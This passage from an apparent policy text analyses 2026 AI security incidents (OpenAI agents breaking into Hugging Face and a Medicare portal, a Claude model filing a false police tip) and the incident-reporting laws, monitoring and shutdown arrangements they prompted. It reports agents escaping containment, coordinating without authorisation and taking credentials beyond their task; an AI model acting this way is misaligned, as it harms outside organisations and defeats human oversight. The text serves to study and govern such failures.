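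OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved with hindsight the monitoring it used in its investigation, so the same system may do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

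OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. To stop a model quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of every copy it is running.

### Who can stop a run now

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Its reports of 26 August set out changes to how staff handle warnings. OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. The procedure will cover:

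- which kinds of behaviour staff must report to more senior people, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents
- which teams must take part in the response
- who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart

The last item fills the largest gap in the old arrangements, but the August plan lists only the decisions, not the posts that will make them. Requiring the head of research to approve a restart would work very differently from requiring the head of security to approve it, because the head of research loses time each day the run is stopped.

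OpenAI's most concrete change is the 30-minute rule. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because responders weren't convinced that they needed to stop it.

A simple calculation supports this default. Suppose a pause costs $50,000, and a severe alert has a 5% chance of being real, in which case ignoring it leads to $5 million in damage. Ignoring the alert then costs $250,000 on average, five times as much as pausing. Pausing is therefore the right choice each time, even though 19 out of 20 alerts will be false. But without a rule, the responder may have to justify those 19 unnecessary pauses to an annoyed research team, while much of the damage they prevent would have fallen on strangers.

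Notifying staff adds to the 30-minute delay. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitoring system identifying a concern, so nearly an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets the targets. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took several hours to extend their access from one of Hugging Face's machines to several groups of them, but it might be too slow for a faster model. OpenAI is working on tools that end a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

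The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI hasn't published the threshold for that category. The rule is also company policy, so OpenAI can change it. If false alarms become frequent, the company will face pressure to raise the threshold, and outsiders may not learn of the change.

Restarting models needs as much care as stopping them. OpenAI's technical report describes case-by-case approval for bringing models back into use, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, later gave the industry similar advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including preparing staff to respond, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume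 work. OpenAI repaired the known weakness before the 7 July restart, but it didn't yet understand how far its containment had failed.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This closed the gap that had left the July tests unmonitored. OpenAI also acknowledged that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, which makes the people who receive the alerts more important.

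### Was it a failure of governance?

OpenAI's explanation is mostly about coordination. It argues that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour can take several kinds of specialist. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the public summary it says that they should have. On this view, the company had capable people and a reasonable plan, but the plan didn't yet cover this kind of event.

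The novelty explains the late-May response better than the later ones. A researcher who sees one agent leave a note for another might reasonably find it curious rather than dangerous. But by 5 July, OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise, and ordinary security practice is to find out how an intruder got in and what else it did before resuming normal work.

Critics consider the failure more serious. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This combines two separate events. The May warning came during training, and OpenAI decided not to stop the test a month later. The correct sequence still reflects badly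 on OpenAI, because it had two chances to act before the July outage.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, argue that everyone responsible for frontier AI is unprepared, including governments and safety researchers. If they are right, replacing OpenAI's managers wouldn't be enough, because their successors would lack the same experience. But inexperience doesn't fully excuse a company that was deliberately testing how well its models could hack.

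*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation that appeared a month after OpenAI's report. The investigation alleges that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no additional security measures followed. The reporters had seen messages, but the employees spoke anonymously.

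OpenAI says information failed to reach the leaders who needed it, whereas the employees say leaders received a warning but gave more weight to the release schedule. Both could be true, because the emails were about weak monitoring in general, while the May team saw a particular agent misbehave. New escalation rules would help information reach leaders, but they would do little about executives who hear a warning and decide to continue. For that, a company needs someone who can stop a test without the agreement of the people responsible for the release date.

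OpenAI's own timeline shows that staff who recognised a problem had no clear duty to stop the test or make sure that senior people understood it. Setting such duties is a matter of governance. Marcus concludes that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing, which goes further than the published evidence supports. Whether executives knowingly accepted the risk depends on emails that the public hasn't seen in full.

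OpenAI did have oversight bodies. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board independently oversees safety and security practices. Both bodies mainly have a checking role. In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI's reports don't cover what the committee knew before July or whether it had ever asked who could stop a test.

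Outsiders also have limited means of judging the managers' decisions. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate independently, but they examined the models' behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. This omission matters most for 27 June, because outsiders cannot tell which reform would have changed the on-call staff's advice without knowing whether those staff lacked authority, misunderstood the activity or feared delaying a release.

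Some critics doubted OpenAI's openness from the start. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's later reports met part of that request, but they included embarrassing dates that critics used against the company. Other companies may conclude it is safer to publish less, although the 27 June decision is the kind of detail they most need to fix their own procedures.

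## Reporting and investigating security incidents

OpenAI decided which dates from the Hugging Face incident to publish. A reporting law limits that choice by specifying what a company must disclose, to whom and how quickly. But the law works only if someone recognises that a reportable event has happened, which is harder with machine learning than with ordinary software.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

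A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. An incident is an event that does harm, or that compromises a system or its data. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. At the clinic, if the technician tests the inbox assistant and finds that it follows instructions in hidden text, that is a vulnerability. If a real letter makes the assistant draft an email containing 300 patient records, that is a near miss if a receptionist refuses to approve the email, and an incident if it is sent.

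These categories are harder to apply to ML when an attack has no visible effect. Suppose an attacker poisons a bank's fraud model in March so that it approves any payment with a certain reference number. The model passes its tests, and the bank discovers the poisoning in June, before the attacker has used the trigger. The bank has a compromised model but no loss. Under a law that defines an incident as damage to the integrity of data, the incident would have begun in March. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property, so the bank would have nothing to report under that Act.

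Break-ins by AI agents can go unnoticed among millions of records of ordinary work. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three it found. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found in August.

### Learning lessons and assigning blame

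International aviation rules keep the investigation of a plane crash's causes separate from any attempt to assign blame. To prevent future crashes, investigators need pilots and engineers to admit mistakes, and people admit less if a prosecutor will use their words against them. An investigation meant to punish must establish who broke which rule, and the people it questions need legal protection.

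The same conflict arises with ML. An engineer who let a test continue despite a warning knows something other developers need to learn, but a lawyer would advise that engineer to keep quiet. Yet a company that faces no penalty can delay telling its victims for as long as it likes. A sensible compromise is to punish companies for hiding incidents and to be more lenient when they report promptly and honestly. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) goes some way towards this by providing that notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, though the company remains liable for whatever caused the incident.

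Investigators need the evidence intact. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A developer can still shut the system down, but it should save the model version and logs before retraining.

### Who must report what

The table includes the GDPR, because it is the law most likely to apply to an ordinary deployer.

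| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, December 2027, with the first high-risk rules |
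| CRA | Manufacturers | Actively exploited vulnerabilities; severe incidents affecting a product's security | The national cyber incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | 11 September 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
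| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Essential services, data centres and certain digital and IT firms | Incidents with a significant actual or potential impact | The regulator and the NCSC | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Not yet in force |
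| GDPR | Controllers | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours | May 2018 |

These deadlines are hard to compare because the events that trigger them differ so much. California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, or losing control of a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition closely follows California's, so its shorter deadline will apply to the same few events.

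The EU code of practice is more demanding about security. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights or the model copying itself to an outside system.

Under most of these laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the event or decides that it qualifies. A company that takes six months to notice a break-in can still meet a 24-hour deadline by reporting it within a day of noticing.

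The clinic that leaked 300 patient records would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. It would also have to tell the patients without undue delay, because leaked diagnoses put them at high risk. The AI company, as a processor, must tell the clinic about any breach it discovers. None of the laws in the table clearly requires the clinic to tell the AI company that the attack worked.

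### The UK bill and its AI amendment

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber security and resilience explanatory note* (2025). The bill extends existing rules on essential services to data centres and to companies that run other firms' IT. SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline* explains that regulators could also apply the rules to critical suppliers, and that fines for serious failures could reach 4% of worldwide turnover. It also describes a survey by VinciWorks, a compliance training company, in which only 10% of professionals were confident that their organisations could meet the new 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and 38% had never tested their process. VinciWorks has a commercial interest in these results, but a firm that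 has never tested its process would probably struggle to write a useful notice in a day.

The original bill covered cyber security in general. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could protect essential services against new threats from AI (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office included the risk of AI systems evading human oversight and promised to examine how organisations could identify and report near misses.

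The government tabled its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. A government factsheet followed on 3 November. Firms don't yet know what they would have to report, because ministers have left the detail to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

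Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as much more than a reporting rule. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. If a British energy company used an American model, or built on one with downloadable weights, the model's developer could become a critical supplier. Even before the amendment, the bill covered firms providing relevant services in the UK wherever they were established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's briefing *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

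Applying the reporting rules to foreign companies makes sense, because the models that British hospitals and utilities use mostly come from abroad, and so does the evidence about how they fail. The rules would be harder to enforce against a company that only publishes free weights, which could ignore a British regulator, than against one that could lose sales to British customers.

Smith's main worry is that Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models, may get them later. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK figure predates the amendment, so it is evidence that delays happen but not of how many more the clause would cause. Smith's complaint about the lack of scrutiny is harder to answer, because the clause arrived at the final stage for substantial amendments and Smith expected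 26 October to be the only real chance to debate it. In early December the bill's reporting duties were still not in force.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model couldn't find the figures. By OpenAI's account, it then gained non-public access, ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. The model was for internal testing and lacked the safety measures in OpenAI's public products, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

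Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) pieced together how the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
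| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the entry. It was unaware of the activity for about 58 of those days and spent the other 26 investigating. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. It had aimed to send a full account once the investigation was complete. That is a poor reason to wait when stolen credentials may still work, which is why the CRA and the UK bill require a short warning first and the details later.

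#### Which rules would have applied?

No law in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 was in force and OpenAI is a Californian company, but nobody died or was injured, and getting past a website's blocks isn't the same as deceiving the developer. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Australia.

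Article 55 was also in force, but it covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released this one. If a released model had done the same thing and the breach counted as serious, the EU code would have given OpenAI until about 20 August to tell the AI Office. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and this was not one. The CRA's reporting duty began on 11 September, the day after OpenAI's email, and would not have applied anyway, because the weakness was in the Australian website and not in a product OpenAI sold. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The GDPR probably did not apply either, since OpenAI reported that its models had accessed no individual records.

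The UK bill could not apply in Australia, but if the portal had belonged to an essential service in Britain, its operator would have had 24 hours after reading OpenAI's email to notify its regulator. Services Australia took four days to pass the news on. A reporting law like the UK's would have applied more easily to the victim's delay than to the developer's.

#### Was it a hack?

In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reported that the portal's own code directed visitors to a part of the service that needed no login. The agent may therefore have followed the site's directions. OpenAI later described the commands and the stolen credentials, which the missing login requirement alone doesn't explain. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not check either account.

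Whether an intruder broke in or the agency's website exposed its files matters more for blame than for prevention. In either case, the agency needed to know quickly so that it could expel the intruder or fix the website. Australia's response combines blame and prevention, with a taskforce, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the police. OpenAI has also promised an Australian taskforce of outside experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026. Any company's lawyers would consider carefully whether to release logs while a police referral remained possible.

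### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

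This incident was close to a pure near miss, because a spam filter stopped a false lead that could have wasted detectives' time or thrown suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

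None of the laws in the table would have required a report. The tip caused no death, injury or serious damage, so the AI Act and the two state laws would not apply. It did not exploit a vulnerability in a product, which rules out the CRA, and it leaked no personal data, which rules out the GDPR. The near-miss reporting that the UK government is considering comes closest to covering it, but the bill protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so a police tip line might fall outside it.

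Anthropic told the agencies anyway and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects them but makes it harder for the owner of a similar website to learn from what happened.

### Voluntary sharing

Two American schemes let organisations share this kind of information voluntarily. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of their use. In 2024 it added a scheme that lets organisations submit incidents and receive anonymised reports from others. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 sets out what companies should tell the agency about an AI incident or vulnerability and how the agency may pass the information on. The playbook relies partly on a 2015 law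 that protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share. Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in late 2025.

There is little evidence that companies use either scheme. Neither MITRE nor CISA appears to publish how many AI incidents it receives. ATLAS held only a few dozen case studies by late 2025, five years after its first version, and many of them describe researchers' demonstrations. Members may share more in private.

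Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from announcements by companies and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily published accounts of their own models' behaviour, but each company set its own threshold for disclosure. OpenAI waited until 24 September to tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its models' activity there, explaining that the activity fell below its disclosure thresholds. Its apology didn't state those thresholds. A shared scheme would work better with a common threshold and a standard form, so that researchers could compare incidents across companies more easily.

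### Can companies report what they don't see?

Carla Baker, a policy director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies can monitor their agents in real time. She points to the Medicare case, which took months to detect and disclose (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Palo Alto Networks sells monitoring tools, so it would benefit if governments agreed with her.

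The Medicare dates mostly support Baker. If OpenAI had been required to report the activity within 24 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard in mid-August instead of on 10 September. That would have cut the delay by about 25 days, but about 59 days would have remained. Faster detection could have shortened the delay more than a faster deadline. The victims could not make up for slow detection, since the Philadelphia police could not tell from a spam tip that a model had written it.

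Searching old records for incidents is slow and can miss some. For its July disclosure, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did, but the search overlooked a set from models that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluation group, and found the January break-in among the missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The larger search found no other break-ins as serious. Establishing that four incidents had happened took a huge effort, and it would have been impossible if the company hadn't kept its transcripts.

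Reporting depends on monitoring, but one company's report can also prompt others to look for incidents of their own. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI found the Medicare entry during its own review after the same incident. Without that first report, Australia might still not know about the entry. Preparing records for an outsider also helped Anthropic notice what its first search had missed.

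A reporting duty on its own can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a firm that keeps no logs may never have to report anything, while a more careful firm has to publish embarrassing dates. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers and deployers to keep records of what their agents do and search them on a fixed schedule. At a clinic with one AI assistant, a technician could read a week of the assistant's outgoing mail in an hour. A company running millions of agent tasks would have to automate the search, and someone outside the company should check for incidents the search misses.

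## What governments owe as regulators and as users

The outside party that checks a company's records is often a government. Governments have three separate jobs in ML security. They supervise companies, which means finding out whether a company has met its legal duties and making it change if it hasn't. They test models independently, so they don't have to take a developer's word for what a model can do. They also secure their own systems, as any deployer must.

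A government can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Testing how well a model can hack won't reveal whether its developer kept proper logs, and a regulator that fines a developer over its logs may itself run software with faults that have gone unfixed for years.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. It works through its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left this date alone, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

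1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents, such as technical documentation and reports on a model.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the documents don't answer its questions, or if the Act's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk. The developer must provide access, which can include source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

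A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. This could fix a problem much faster than a legal fight, provided the commitments are specific. A promise to cut off internet access during hacking tests, for example, would be much easier to check and enforce than a promise to "strengthen containment".

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so it avoids the delays seen with the GDPR, which authorities in 27 countries enforce. It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. Two OpenAI staff reportedly emailed their worries to executives before the Hugging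 Face incident, and employees with similar worries could now report them to the Commission.

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In mid-October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

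Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson for the European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The reported plan doesn't mention Google, although Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

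Formal proceedings can take a long time to lead to a fine. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of the Commission's early cases under the Act produced a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that these cases still changed how platforms behaved, because the companies saw that the Commission was willing to act.

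The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If she is right, the decision on OpenAI and Anthropic is one of the most important the AI Office will make.

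### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents were taking part in tests when they broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. Gori says in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

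The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could build a case by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

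A good reason to exempt research is that a university group that never releases its experimental models has no customers to protect and would waste time preparing compliance documents for each prototype. This reason doesn't apply to a test whose agents reach a stranger's computer, because the stranger needs the same protection whether the agent came from a product or an experiment.

The exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market, so whether it applies may differ from model to model. OpenAI's agents used two models, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of them as the flagship Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe when it ran the tests, it would find the exemption harder to claim for Sol than for an unreleased model running beside it.

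In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the AI Act required. If the duty to report applied to that escape, the exemption can't cover everything that happens during testing. But courts have the final say on what the Act means, and they may disagree with the Commission.

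The Commission has another argument because OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice, whose commitments extend to unreleased models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. But the code is formally voluntary, so a company could reply that signing it didn't extend the Act to activities that legislators left out.

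Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its powers will be of little use. It can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a developer can say it has shut down the model and moved on to a different one. Pandit wants regulators to spell out the precautions they could require, such as restricting internet access until a developer has solved the safety problem. That would do more to prevent another break-in than removing a product from sale.

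### Investigations in the United States

American regulators are relying on older laws, since Congress hasn't set security duties for frontier developers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

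The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long and seek documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to question other AI organisations and make top executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

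The request for marketing materials suggests that deception would be an easier case to bring than unfairness. To show that weak security was unfair, the FTC would have to prove substantial injury to consumers, but the known victims were mostly companies and public bodies. In a deception case, it could compare what a developer told its customers about safety with what the developer's staff knew. A company that advertised careful testing while running hacking tests without its usual monitoring would have to explain the discrepancy.

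State attorneys general moved earlier. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general from 15 states ask OpenAI to preserve all records of the Hugging Face incident |
| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI for documents and data about the incident |
| Early September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation of the incident |
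| 30 September | Bonta subpoenas OpenAI as part of an investigation of "incidents", in the plural |

In their letter of 3 August, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, but they didn't accuse it of a specific offence. Their request to keep records mattered mainly because agents' logs can run to millions of pages, and a company that deletes old logs on a fixed schedule could destroy evidence without meaning to. A subpoena goes further because it requires the company to hand over the records or persuade a court that it needn't.

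California's investigation could matter most. Bonta is also monitoring whether the AI industry complies with California law, which now includes SB 53. His office enforces SB 53, so it can examine whether OpenAI followed its own published safety framework, and it doesn't have to show that any consumer lost money.

### What Congress and the White House could add

The FTC and the states are investigating events that have already happened. Several proposals in Congress would let the government act sooner, including the FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports and the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models. Soares reported in July that other legislators want developers to build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes bipartisan legislation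 that raised the possibility of the government itself shutting down dangerous systems.

A shutdown power is useful only if the official who holds it knows that something is wrong. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own test with the break-in at Hugging Face, so an official with the power to stop the test would have had no reason to use it in time. For a shutdown power to work, the proposals on audits and reporting would have to work first.

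Dempsey also lists a White House task force among the responses. It can coordinate agencies and recommend rules, but it can't give the FTC or anyone else powers over developers that Congress hasn't granted. Dempsey suspects that much of the activity in Washington may be "churn", though some of it could have real effects. In early December, the investigations by the states and the FTC were still the main domestic legal pressure on American developers.

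### Australia as victim and regulator

Australia's government had to respond to an intrusion into one of its own websites, the Medicare statistics portal. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed 18 recommendations on AI safety in November, and connects them with incident reporting, developers' accountability and government oversight. Developers will have new legal or contractual duties to Australia only when its parliament or a regulator turns the recommendations into rules, or when companies accept them in contracts.

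A government that is the victim has first-hand evidence of what went wrong, but it also has a conflict of interest. The agency that ran the portal was slow to pass on OpenAI's warning, and a government in that position may prefer to discuss the developer's failures rather than its own. Australia's parliamentary inquiry could correct for this if it examines the agency as closely as it examines OpenAI.

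### Who tests the models

Three public bodies do most of the work discussed here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work. The EU's AI Office also tests models, but it is mainly a regulator.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Unclear | 145, including 38 in its AI safety team |
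| How it gets models | Developers agree to share them | Developers agree to share them | Developers must provide access if the AI Act applies |
| What it can do about a dangerous model | Advise ministers and the developer | Advise the government and the developer | Order changes, restrict or recall the model; the Commission can fine the developer |

The UK has many more testers than the EU, but it lacks the EU's legal right to access models. The staff figures aren't strictly comparable, because the UK counts technical specialists, while the 38 members of the EU's AI safety team may include lawyers and administrators. If they do, the gap in technical expertise is wider than the figures suggest.

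Reports of the AI Office's size also differ. In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for the new powers. McNeil wrote that the office was adding 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, which may be true of its legal powers but seems doubtful for its staffing.

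The AI Office can draw on the expertise of the Scientific Panel, whose members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Outside experts can help with difficult evaluations, but few people are qualified to assess frontier models, and developers also want to hire them. Touzet advises concentrating on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

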